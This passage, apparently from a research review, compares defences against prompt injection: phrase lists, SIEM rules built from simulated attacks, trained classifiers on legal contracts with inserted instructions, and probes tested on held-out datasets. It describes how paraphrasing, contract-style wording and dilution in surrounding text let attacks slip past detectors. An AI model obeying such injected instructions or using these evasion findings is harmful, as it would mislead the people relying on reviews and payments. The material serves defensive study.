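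Conditionals don't fit either class neatly. Like negation, they have only a few common words in English, such as "if" and "unless", but the list did worse on them, with an F1 of only 0.64. One likely reason is ambiguity, since "ask her if she has access" contains "if" but sets no condition. Conditions are also more like hedges in where they appear. When the developer restricted the check to the matched sentence, as for negation, the gate's precision on a set of real memories fell from 0.34 to 0.31 and its estimated recall from 0.33 to 0.21, because some real conditions were in neighbouring sentences.

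Even negation is closed only in a narrow sense. "She lacks access" and "the request failed" deny something without an obvious negative word. The tests covered only the kinds of cue that the annotators had marked. They show that a list can cover explicit negation words, but not that it can recognise every denial.

Du and colleagues provide some independent support. With help from a clinician and a linguist, they collected nine expressions for the definite absence of a condition and 30 for its possible presence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify expressions by certainty, did best on definite absence, with an F1 of 94.6 out of 100, and worst on possible presence, at 67.0. The number of expressions may not fully explain this gap, because a model can also confuse "possible" with similar levels of certainty such as "probable", whereas definite absence is more distinct.

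### The witness can clear a flag but not raise one

For the open classes, factwash can call a small language model that the developer calls a witness. The model reads one sentence and reports whether it marks the claim as uncertain and whether it attributes the claim to someone. It doesn't compare the memory with the source or decide what to block. For each "yes", it must quote the words that support the answer, and code checks that they occur in the sentence. If they don't, factwash ignores the answer and keeps the word list's result. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the answer.

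On test sets of 200 sentences per class, the witness's recall was higher than the list's by 17 percentage points for hedges and 15 for attribution, with equal precision. A model can therefore recognise many expressions that the list lacks.

The gate doesn't gain this recall in use, however, because the witness runs only on memories that the list has already flagged, and it may only lower a verdict. Suppose a source contains "unconfirmed" and the memory contains "pending confirmation". If the second phrase isn't on the list, the gate flags a lost hedge, and the witness can clear the flag because the doubt survived. The witness therefore improves precision, at a cost of about one cent per hundred writes, but it can't catch memories that the list wrongly passed, just as the refund check can't catch what its detector missed.

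The developer also tried letting the witness flag memories that the list had passed. An early version reached 100% recall on the adversarial items, but the developer had written its prompt while looking at the failures, and it contained exact phrases from the held-out items. This repeated the mistake of judging the forty terms on the items they came from. Without those phrases, recall was 93%, although the developer had still seen the items.

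On real memories, the witness raised three verdicts and all three were wrong, so recall stayed the same and precision fell by 7 points. The developer suggests that the list had already caught most of the detectable failures, which left the witness with cases that models tend to get wrong. Three verdicts are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a good reason not to assume that success on constructed items carries over to real ones.

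### A model judge does better on unusual wording

A simpler design would give a language model both texts and ask whether the memory would mislead a later reader. The developer compared this design with the gate on 44 real memories, 20 of which were bad. The gate caught 95% of the bad ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30% and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%. However, a larger share of the gate's flags were false alarms.

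The judges' explanations suggest that they often passed a bad memory because it preserved the core fact, even though it had dropped the doubt about that fact. On the adversarial items, however, a judge caught nearly twice as many bad memories as the gate did. A model can recognise an unusual hedge, but it may not treat the loss of an ordinary one as important. The developer tried only one wording of the question, so a different one might have produced better judges.

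The gate's 95% recall is probably an overestimate too. It had the same recall on 109 real memories, but the developer used those memories to choose the matching threshold, so this was not a held-out test. Precision on them was 73%.

Precision was much lower on memories that a model extracted from business emails. The developer labelled 101 of these without seeing the gate's verdicts, and 94 were usable. Only about a third of the flagged memories were bad, mainly because the failure factwash is meant to detect was rare. Of 29 bad memories, 27 contained false or invented claims and only two had lost a hedge or something similar. Among 20 bad memories from conversations constructed to contain hearsay, 11 had this fault. A team considering such a gate should therefore first check a sample of its own memories for lost doubt or attribution.

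### Storing the doubt as a field

Kwon later tried to avoid the open class by changing the memory format. The new record has separate fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. The certainty field takes one of four values: asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified.

Models also preserved this format better. When Kwon asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to compress notes into very little space, it kept the claim's standing in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with a remark in brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. The gain was similar for both models, but many records still lost the information or disappeared.

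Code can compare the finished record with its source. If the source contains a hedge, the certainty field must not read "asserted"; if the source names a speaker, the source field must not be empty. A record with missing fields counts as malformed and never passes. These rules are closer to a deterministic check because they test field values instead of searching the memory for phrases. But the certainty rule still depends on recognising hedges in the source, which is ordinary text, and the wordings of a hedge are an open class.

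The change of format can also make the factwash gate report a loss of doubt where there was none. The entry "CERTAINTY: hedged" preserves the doubt but contains no word on the gate's list.

### Evidence from one developer

Factwash comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, who built the tool, wrote both adversarial sets and labelled the emails. When the researcher relabelled 40 of the email memories, only 28 received the same label. That uncertainty affects the results on real memories more than it affects the contrast between 92% and 14%, which comes from items constructed to have known answers.

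Fourteen bad memories are enough to show that the 92% figure did not carry over, but too few to reliably distinguish 14% from 29% in the later comparison. Estimating a recall of about 29% to within 5 percentage points either way would take roughly 300 bad memories.

It is also unclear how well either figure applies elsewhere. The developer wrote the items to defeat a word list, so they probably understate its recall on ordinary memories. In real use, a model drops "rumor has it" to save space, not to evade a detector. Attackers who rephrase on purpose, as in LLMail-Inject, have every reason to look for wording that a detector misses. But some attacks may depend on fixed commands or formats that are easier to list than expressions of doubt, so rules written from attack patterns need their own tests.

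The distinction between closed and open classes is based on four properties in one language, and only negation was a clear example of a closed class. The developer sensibly proposes testing the distinction further by predicting how well lists will work for other kinds of expression, such as verbs of reported speech, and then measuring how well they do.

Kwon's study of memory formats shows why test size and advance predictions both matter. With ten claims, the benefit of labelled fields was 3.7 points on each of the two models, too little to distinguish from zero. With sixty claims, it was over 15 points on each. Kwon then published a prediction and a decision rule, wrote sixty more claims and tested them on Haiku. The benefit was 15.6 points, almost the same as before.

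A similar test of factwash would start by freezing the list. Someone other than the developer would then write several hundred new items, and a second person would label them without seeing the gate's output. If the developer had predicted recall near 0.9 for lost negations and near 0.5 for lost attributions, and the results agreed, the explanation would have much better support than it gets from four catches in 14.

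## Pattern rules written from simulated and published attacks

Attackers reuse wordings that have worked before, and researchers publish them, so developers can compile them into phrase lists. Older security software relies on the same reuse when it searches files and network traffic for signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) brought this approach to language models in *garak*, a tool that sends a model up to thousands of attack prompts and inspects the responses. Some of its detectors search those responses for fixed strings that indicate success. Its developers noted that a signature detects a single known issue and doesn't generalise to unseen ones, so they added trained classifiers.

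Garak reports which attacks succeeded, and people then have to write rules to detect them. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) automates this step and tests the resulting rules on prompts from other collections.

### From a successful probe to a rule

Many companies run simulated attacks on their own systems to find out whether their monitoring would notice a real intruder. The monitoring often takes place in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and raises an alert when an entry matches a rule. Normally an analyst studies each successful attack and writes the rule by hand. Maiorano's system works as follows:

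1. An engine sends prepared attacks, called probes, to a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. There are 17 probes, each with a permanent identifier. Another 23 target a web shop.
2. When a probe gets through, the engine records a finding. This includes the probe's identifier, its severity and its category in the risk lists of OWASP, a security community.
3. Code uses the category to select one of 23 templates.
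4. The code combines the template with details of the finding and writes a rule in Sigma, a format that other programs can convert for different SIEM products. The rule contains a link back to the finding.

In one run, eight of the 17 chatbot probes got through, and each of the eight produced a rule. Every category in the collection has a template, so any probe that got through was certain to produce a rule, and the result is not evidence that the rules detect attacks.

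All the detection logic comes from the template. The template for database attacks, for example, lists fragments typical of such attacks. The code never copies the probe's words into the rule, because a rule made from them would recognise that probe and little else. Leaving them out also makes it meaningful to test the rules on attacks from other sources.

The separation is incomplete because whoever writes a template knows what attacks in the category usually look like. The keywords in the first prompt injection template cover the tricks in at least four of the six probes in that category. Templates also produce near-duplicate rules. Three findings led to three prompt injection rules that matched exactly the same prompts in a later test, so adding rules doesn't necessarily cover more attacks.

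Maiorano calls the procedure deterministic because the same finding always produces the same rule, apart from the date, but the rule is still a phrase list.

### Four scores on the same 50 prompts

Maiorano tested the prompt injection rules on 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The first version contained only keywords and matched none of the prompts. Its keywords came from well-known jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, but AdvBench prompts ask for something harmful in plain language.

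Maiorano then added 19 terms for harmful subjects, such as malware and fraud, and two regular expressions that look for a verb such as "write" or "create" together with a harmful object. A prototype matched 31 of the 50 prompts, and the engine's implementation of the same approach matched 30. Maiorano doesn't explain the difference, but it is negligible.

The number fell to 15 when the rules ran in OpenSearch, a search system that can serve as a SIEM. The earlier tests had ignored capitalisation, but OpenSearch treated "Create" and "create" as different words. It also didn't support the word-boundary markers in many of the patterns, so Maiorano had to remove them. That should make a pattern match more text, so capitalisation probably caused most of the drop. The AdvBench prompts quoted in the study begin with a capitalised verb, while the published regular expression lists its verbs in lower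 case.

The eight rules for web attacks matched nothing once the markers were gone, so they raised no false alarms on 50 harmless web requests. This would have looked like an excellent result if Maiorano hadn't traced the cause. The release gate Jeon studied had a similar fault, since it found no violations in cases that had never run.

The chatbot rules also raised fewer false alarms in OpenSearch, matching two of 26 harmless prompts (7.7%), down from four in the prototype. These prompts came from fields such as security journalism and staff training, where harmless text often resembles an attack, so the rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower. The sample is very small, and the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 24%.

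### Was AdvBench still a held-out set?

Maiorano describes AdvBench as held out in all four tests because the person who wrote the templates had never seen its prompts. This is reasonable for the score of zero, but that score prompted the new rules. In explaining the failure, Maiorano quotes AdvBench prompts about identity theft and malware, and both terms are among the additions. Anyone might have chosen such obvious terms without AdvBench, but the test had shown what kind of prompt the next version needed to match, so the later scores can't count as results on unseen data. The problem is milder than with factwash's forty terms, which came directly from the misses on the test items.

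HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, provides a cleaner test because Maiorano reports no changes to the rules after seeing its results. In OpenSearch, the rules matched seven of 50 HarmBench prompts, or 14%, compared with 30% for AdvBench. Part of the gap may be due to subject matter, since the HarmBench sample includes topics the templates did not target, such as chemical weapons and misinformation. But a test of how well the rules generalize ought to include subjects their author didn't anticipate. Chance may also have contributed to the gap, because each sample had only 50 prompts.

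The 14% match rate on HarmBench prompts looks even weaker because the same rules also matched 7.7% of harmless prompts. The samples are too small to establish that the rules match HarmBench prompts more often than harmless prompts on related subjects.

Shire and Kim (2026) wrote the keyword and regular-expression rules in *PIDS-Bench* before the evaluation and didn't adjust them to the results. They compare trained detectors against these rules as a lower bound.

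### Harmful requests are a different target

AdvBench and HarmBench have a more basic limitation as tests of prompt injection rules, because their prompts are users' requests for harmful content. A prompt injection often asks for something that sounds innocent. The demand in the caterer's email to pay a different account mentions no harmful subject, so the terms added for AdvBench would probably not catch it.

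The score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well the keywords detect new prompt injections, and the rise to 31 doesn't show that the rules became better at detecting them. Maiorano mostly added a detector for harmful subjects, under a heading that covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks.

Corll initially made a similar mistake with reworded prompts from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. The linear classifier and Prompt Guard 2 both caught only about 21% of them. This looked like a limit common to both detectors until Corll inspected the prompts and found that they asked directly for harmful content, without trying to override instructions. Corll no longer treats the result as a measure of injection detection. The same confusion affects training data. Of 167 examples that Corll's review removed, 34.1% were harmful requests mislabelled as prompt injections.

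A better test of a phrase list changes the wording of attacks but keeps their aim. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) reports such a test of a phrase-based filter that had blocked every jailbreak and every attempt to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in a fixed set of attacks. Gemini, Google's language model, paraphrased 60 attack templates five times each. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for system prompt extraction. The same rewording did not weaken a token budget, which addressed other threats, and it would not weaken a limit on refunds either.

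### One pack of patterns on six datasets

Munirathinam's tests of prompt-shield, an open-source library, show that a pattern list's recall depends strongly on the attacks used to test it. The library includes a pack of 26 regular-expression detectors, which Munirathinam ran alone and then with two new detectors. The alignment detector compares text with 187 known attack sequences, allowing for synonyms and inserted words, and the style detector looks for sudden changes in writing style.

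| Dataset | Attacks caught, pack alone | Attacks caught, with both new detectors | Harmless items flagged, pack alone | Harmless items flagged, with both new detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject | no attacks in set | no attacks in set | 3 of 339 (0.9%) | 13 of 339 (3.8%) |
| LLMail-Inject (sample) | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) | 980 of 1,000 (98.0%) | no harmless items in set | no harmless items in set |
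| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 (25.0%) | 44 of 176 (25.0%) | 56 of 176 (31.8%) | 56 of 176 (31.8%) |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 18 of 35 (51.4%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) | 14 of 97 (14.4%) |
| Synthetic documents | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The same patterns caught 1.7% of the attacks in deepset and 97.8% of those in LLMail-Inject. Munirathinam explains that the deepset attacks are mostly paraphrases, while the LLMail-Inject sample is mostly direct commands to override instructions, which the pack targets. A developer who tested the pack on only one of these datasets would conclude that it catches either almost no attacks or almost all of them.

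On AgentHarm, the pack flagged a larger share of the harmless items than of the harmful ones. This dataset tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, so it again measures something other than prompt injection. The patterns matched words for administrative actions, which legitimate requests also use. How many false alarms a pattern list raises evidently depends on what the harmless text is about, though such lists are often said to raise few.

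The alignment detector accounted for every change on the five public datasets. The style detector ignores inputs of fewer than 100 tokens, and most of the items were shorter than that. On deepset, the alignment detector caught 13 more attacks with no new false alarms. On NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, it flagged ten more prompts. On AgentDojo, it caught one more attack and added three false alarms.

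On the synthetic documents, either new detector was enough to catch the six attacks that the pack had missed, but Munirathinam had built those documents knowing what the detectors measured. On the 50 fresh business documents, all the detectors together caught 22 of 30 attacks and flagged two of 20 clean documents. They caught all 18 attempts to send data out, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. The style detector by itself caught no attacks and flagged two clean documents, so it probably caused both of the combined detectors' false alarms.

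Munirathinam also tested the pack alone on three attack collections that were not used to design it. It caught 64.0% of 200 attacks built from published templates, 55.2% of 5,968 generated with garak and 85.2% of 2,108 from InjecAgent, a benchmark of manipulated tool results. Across these collections, it caught on average about 99% of attempts to steal data and 92% of explicit commands to override instructions, but only 37% of instructions that read like ordinary requests.

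Munirathinam concludes that pattern matching levels off at 35% to 45% on such requests. Individual rates ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%, so the 35% to 45% figure is better read as a rough average than a ceiling. A large test collection can also be less varied than its size suggests. The 200 template attacks fill in only five templates with different texts and tasks. The pack caught every attack from two of the templates and 40% of those from the other three. Another 200 attacks from the same templates would add little evidence about how the pack handles new wordings.

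### A phrase filter in service

OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to models from many providers, offers a free prompt injection filter based on regular expressions. Some of the patterns come from OWASP's guide to preventing prompt injection.

By default, the filter scans the text of every message in a request, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and text returned by tools. It also scans tool-call arguments that arrive as a string. To catch disguised phrases, it looks for misspellings, decodes some encoded text and replaces look-alike letters. A misspelled phrase counts only if the corrected version matches one of the exact patterns. These steps help the filter catch altered copies of known phrases, but not new wordings of the same instruction.

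The filter doesn't scan files, images, audio, tool-call arguments sent as structured objects, or several fields that hold a model's reasoning. It also passes on search results, documents and tool results unscanned when they are in some providers' own formats. A developer who assumes that the filter scans everything the model reads could leave the pipeline with no screening for indirect prompt injection.

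A match has one of three consequences, depending on the customer's settings:

- Flag records the match and forwards the request unchanged.
- Redact replaces the matched text with a placeholder and forwards the rest.
- Block rejects the whole request before it reaches the model.

OpenRouter recommends that customers start with flag to see how often the filter matches their real traffic. Customers can exempt phrases they know to be safe and report false alarms, though a report doesn't restore a request the filter has already blocked.

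The company acknowledges that "pattern screening is a filter, not a security boundary," and tells customers to keep authorisation and human approval where their tools run. If a customer follows this advice and checks every tool call, the filter's misses don't lower the check's recall, unlike the misses of the detector that decided which refunds to check.

### Where pattern lists are useful

Pattern lists are most useful against attacks that people reuse with little change, such as the direct commands in the LLMail-Inject sample. They are also cheap enough to run on jobs where a trained detector would be impractical. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), for example, describes a search of more than 1.2 billion web pages for injected instructions. The search used a list of 3,963 known phrases because the researchers judged trained detectors too expensive at that scale. In a survey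 like this, a missed injection makes the count too low but doesn't expose an agent to an attack.

A phrase list is also easy to audit, because anyone can see which pattern matched. Maiorano's rules are easier still to audit, because an analyst can follow the link in each rule from an alert to the finding and then to the probe behind it. A team can compare two versions of a rule line by line and knows which template to correct when the rule is wrong. A language model that writes rules can cover attacks that have no template, but its output may change with the model version or the prompt, so the team would have to review the rules again.

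It is less certain whether templates save work. Maiorano estimates that a template takes two to four hours to write and a rule written by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a template starts to save time after about four to eight findings in its category. These figures come from internal observation, not a timed study. The estimate also holds only if an analyst would otherwise write a separate rule for every finding. The three prompt injection rules matched exactly the same prompts, so an analyst could have covered those prompts with one rule.

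## Trained detectors on legal contracts and on unseen datasets

A trained detector learns from labelled examples, so it can give a high score to a phrase that appears in none of them, without anyone having to write down the wording of the attack. How well this works depends on what the examples have in common. The detector may learn to respond to a purpose that the attacks in the training data share, but if they also share a vocabulary or a format, it may learn that instead, because either one is enough to separate the training examples.

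Legal contracts are a hard test for trained detectors because they consist largely of instructions, nearly all addressed to people rather than to the model. A company that reviews contracts with a language model often receives the text from the other party, who might add a passage telling the model to report, say, that the contract contains no service guarantee. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven freely available trained detectors on attacks of this kind in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*.

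### Each contract compared with its own original

The study used 683 commercial contracts from a production review service, which remain private, and 510 contracts from CUAD, a public collection of contracts filed with the US securities regulator. All three authors work at Ivo AI, which sells contract-review software. They wrote or generated all the attacks themselves because few real cases are on record.

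Most of the detectors read 512 tokens at a time, and two read 2,048, as their vendors recommend. Heimann and colleagues therefore cut each contract into chunks and flagged the contract if any chunk scored above the default threshold of 0.5. The median contract had 13 chunks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of chunks and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag about 12% of contracts of that length.

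The detection test used 14 passages written for the purpose, each inserted into 60 contracts from each collection. Nine are attacks of the kind such detectors should catch. They direct an automated reviewer to give a false answer, give no answer or rely on a single clause. Three others contain no instruction and only claim that the matter is already settled or lies outside the contract. The other two are harmless controls: an ordinary clause about sending notices, and a request that AI reviewers mention the contract's date.

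The study reports AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and the value doesn't depend on a threshold. Heimann and colleagues compared each altered contract with the same contract before the insertion, because differences between contracts would otherwise hide the effect of the attack. For Protect AI's classifier, ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract accounted for 97.6% of the variation in scores on the private collection, and the choice of passage accounted for almost none. The researchers also compared contracts before and after inserting harmless passages, to see whether a detector responds to attacks or to any change in the text.

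### Clean contracts that look like attacks

The table shows most of the detectors, a phrase list and two prompted language models. Both AUC columns are for the private collection.

| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | AUC for attacks | AUC for harmless passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0.681 | 0.354 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 0.828 | 0.717 |
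| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.358 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.833 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.533 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.625 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% | 0.513 | 0.550 |
| Five regular expressions | 0.29% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 | 0.696 |
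| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.642 |

Two detectors flagged more than nine in ten private contracts and every public one. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged no clean contracts, but only because it rarely flags anything, and it ranked attacks barely better than chance. Horizon Labs' detector, which was trained specifically on injections in documents, ranked attacks best of the eleven. However, inserting harmless passages raised its score almost as reliably, so much of what it detects is the insertion itself. A newer version isn't necessarily better, since ProtectAI v2 flagged about a hundred times as many clean private contracts as v1.

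The phrase list is five regular expressions that Heimann and colleagues wrote from published attack vocabulary before they scored any contract. It flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones, and caught 22.2% of the attacks. No trained detector matched it on both false alarms and recall. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, Horizon Labs' detector caught more attacks than the list, with 38.0% on the private collection and 31.5% on the public one. PIGuard caught 31.3% on the public collection but 4.6% on the private one.

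The list is still a poor defence, since it caught only two of the nine attack passages, presumably the two in textbook wording. Nine passages are too few to rank the list reliably against the better detectors. But the comparison shows that the detectors' training helped them little with contracts.

### Wording against function

To find out what the detectors respond to, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences from every combination of five factors:

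- the function of the instruction (five harmful and one harmless)
- the addressee ("you" or an AI system)
- the verb ("must" or "shall")
- the opening (none, a stock attack phrase or a standard contract phrase)
- the topic (seven contract subjects)

Changing one of the five factors at a time isolates its effect. Three detectors gave nearly every sentence the maximum score, so no change could raise their scores much. For the other eight, the stock attack phrase raised the average score by 0.46 to 0.90. The larger Prompt Guard 2's average rose from 0.04 to 0.94.

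Whether an instruction was harmful or harmless mattered far less. Wolf Defender flagged harmful instructions more often than harmless ones by 27.9 percentage points, and TestSavant by 13.6. The gap was below 10 points for the other nine detectors, including Horizon Labs', which flagged harmless instructions slightly more often. Naming an AI system as the addressee lowered most detectors' scores, even though an instruction to an AI system is one of the more suspicious things a contract can contain.

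The standard contract phrase had little effect on most detectors, but it raised ProtectAI v2's score as much as the attack phrase did. That may help explain why this detector flagged so many clean contracts.

Some detectors caught mainly one kind of attack. PIGuard flagged 60.7% of the sentences that told the reviewer to leave something out, and at most 21.4% of those with any other harmful function. ProtectAI v1 flagged 29 of the 280 harmful sentences, and 28 of those 29 told the reviewer to leave something out.

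These two detectors might have learned to recognise that function, or only the way the researchers had phrased it. To find out which, Heimann and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra Light, a language model, write new attacks for four other review questions without seeing the original passages or their categories. It also wrote a harmless passage of similar length to pair with each attack. PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 caught a much smaller share of the new attacks, which suggests that they had responded to particular phrasing. Factwash's recall fell similarly when its word list was applied to new items, although nobody had fitted PIGuard or ProtectAI v1 to the first set of passages.

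Most of the other detectors scored about the same on the new attacks. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because five of the eleven already flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. To check the procedure, the model also wrote 12 blunt attacks in textbook vocabulary, and six of the eleven detectors missed them.

Heimann and colleagues cite a related conclusion from Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). That paper tested detectors on the output of agents' tools and concluded that the detectors respond to the form of the input, not to the injection itself.

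### Attacks diluted by the surrounding text

A detector that flags an attack in isolation may still miss it in a document, because one score has to represent the whole window of text. Heimann and colleagues measured this by scoring each attack passage alone and then inside contracts. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four passages written in the style of a prompt when they were scored alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. PIGuard flagged all four alone, but only 54% of the contracts that contained them. The drop was much smaller for the larger Prompt Guard 2, which flagged two of the four alone and 90% of the contracts that contained those two.

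The other five attacks were worded like contract clauses, and most detectors flagged few or none of them even when tested outside a contract. The larger Prompt Guard 2 and Wolf Defender flagged none, and PIGuard flagged one. Horizon Labs' detector flagged two, and 54% of the contracts that contained those two, but it also flagged 38% of the contracts with harmless passages.

Shorter chunks would reduce dilution, but they give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and some detectors handle short text badly. The deepset and DistilBERT detectors flagged nearly every fragment of ordinary contract text once the fragment reached 16 to 24 tokens. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 64-token fragments 37.3 percentage points more often than 96-token ones.

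Dilution can happen in short documents too. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found that ProtectAI v2's average score for a set of mildly worded injected instructions fell from 0.523 when they stood alone to 0.070 when they were placed in short emails and tables. Meaningless filler of the same length did not lower the score, so the drop came from the ordinary text around the instructions, not from the added length.

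### Prompted models and a cascade

Heimann and colleagues also prompted two general language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.8, to judge each chunk. The prompt defines manipulation by whom an instruction targets and what effect it has. Both models ranked attacks far better than any trained detector did. They also caught some of the passages that merely claim a matter is settled, while the trained detectors missed almost all such passages.

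Haiku's main weakness was flagging the harmless request to mention the contract's date, which it did in 80.0% of the contracts containing that request. In the 504-sentence test, it had flagged at most about 6% of the harmless instructions. Results on isolated sentences can therefore be misleading for prompted models too.

In the study's cheapest good solution, Haiku reads every chunk and Opus checks only the chunks Haiku flags. This cascade caught 90.0% of the attacks in the private collection, with no false positives on clean contracts or the harmless request. It cost 6.5 times less than running Opus on everything, and only 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone. Raising Haiku's threshold to 95% confidence was a worse way to reduce false alarms, because recall fell to 84.4% and Haiku still flagged the harmless request in 65.0% of cases.

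This is the trigger arrangement from the refund example, with Haiku as the trigger. Opus confirmed every attack that Haiku caught, so the second stage did not reduce recall, but the 10% of attacks that Haiku missed never reached Opus. Claude Code's auto mode also classifies in two stages.

The prompted models were probably tested on only a sample of the contracts, so their false positive rates are uncertain. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% correspond to one and three contracts out of 60, and no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 gives either percentage. If Opus flagged none of 60 clean contracts, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

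The researchers wrote both the attack passages and the prompt that defines an attack, which may favour the prompted models. Ivo AI also has a commercial interest in showing that contract review can be made safe. The study did not measure delay. It also did not test whether the attacks would have changed a reviewer's answer, so its recall figures are not a direct measure of attacks prevented.

A prompted model's performance also depends on its prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and recall on indirect injections ranged from 11.0% to 93.0%. The prompt with the highest recall told the model to act as a security analyst. With that prompt, the model also flagged 18.9% of harmless items overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

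### Leaving out a whole dataset

Contracts are an unusual kind of text, and most of these detectors were probably trained on few of them. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, looked for the same weakness in 18 datasets of more ordinary material. The datasets contain about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious, and cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information.

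Researchers usually test a detector on such a collection with cross-validation. They divide the items into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. No test item appears in the training data, but every dataset contributes items to both the training and test data. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which means training on all the datasets except one and testing on the one left out.

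Fomin trained probes on the internal activations of four language models:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Six of the datasets come with an official test set. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on these sets because their items came from the same sources as the training items. Although the test items were held out from training, this score doesn't measure how well the detector would do on text from a new source.

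The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. When a whole dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% for one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% for another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent without training on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A developer would have no reason to expect either result from the cross-validation scores alone.

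Some of the drop may come from the mix of injections and harmful requests across the datasets. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, both of which contain harmful requests rather than injections. When Fomin removed both from training, combined accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The probe had evidently learned about each set from the other, and learned much less about harmful requests from the remaining datasets.

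The study covers probes that need access to a model's internals, so the exact gaps may not apply to classifiers that read text. Fomin also ran two text classifiers, as released, on the same collection. ProtectAI v2 caught 8.0% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless items, whereas in the other study it flagged 60.61% of private contracts. A deepset classifier caught nearly all attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless items, much as the deepset detector did on contracts.

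### Features that identify the source

One explanation for the gap is that a detector can learn to recognise a text's source and infer the label from it. Six of the datasets in Fomin's final comparison contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A probe that recognises the layout of a business email can label the whole Enron email collection correctly without learning anything about attacks. The sources are also easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

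Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Fomin trained a detector that gives each feature a weight, retrained it without each dataset in turn, and divided each feature's new weight by its original weight. The lowest ratio is the feature's retention. If leaving out one dataset cuts a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.6, its lowest value in any retraining, its retention is 0.3, and much of its usefulness to the detector came from that dataset.

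Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend on the chosen cut-off. For Llama, the share rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

The shortcuts may not cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also tried to remove the directions in the probe's activations that best identify datasets, but this lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to also help identify attacks. None of the seven remedies tested closed the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

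The gap also appears outside single-label datasets, averaging 12.5 points across five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text. These figures cover only a change of source, not how a detector performs when attackers respond to it, as they did in LLMail-Inject.

### Trigger words in harmless text

A detector can also learn to treat a single word, such as "ignore", as a sign of attack if the word is common in attacks and rare in the harmless training text. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test set, NotInject, to measure the false alarms that result. The paper identified words that are much more frequent in known injections than in ordinary prompts, filtered out irrelevant ones, and used language models to write harmless sentences around the rest. The set has 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

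Biswas ran three released detectors on the NotInject sentences, using thresholds that flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46.0% of the sentences, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19.2% and the smaller one 13.0%. Munirathinam's 26 hand-written patterns flagged 0.9% of them. Training had made the detectors more sensitive to suspicious words than a list of complete attack phrases is.

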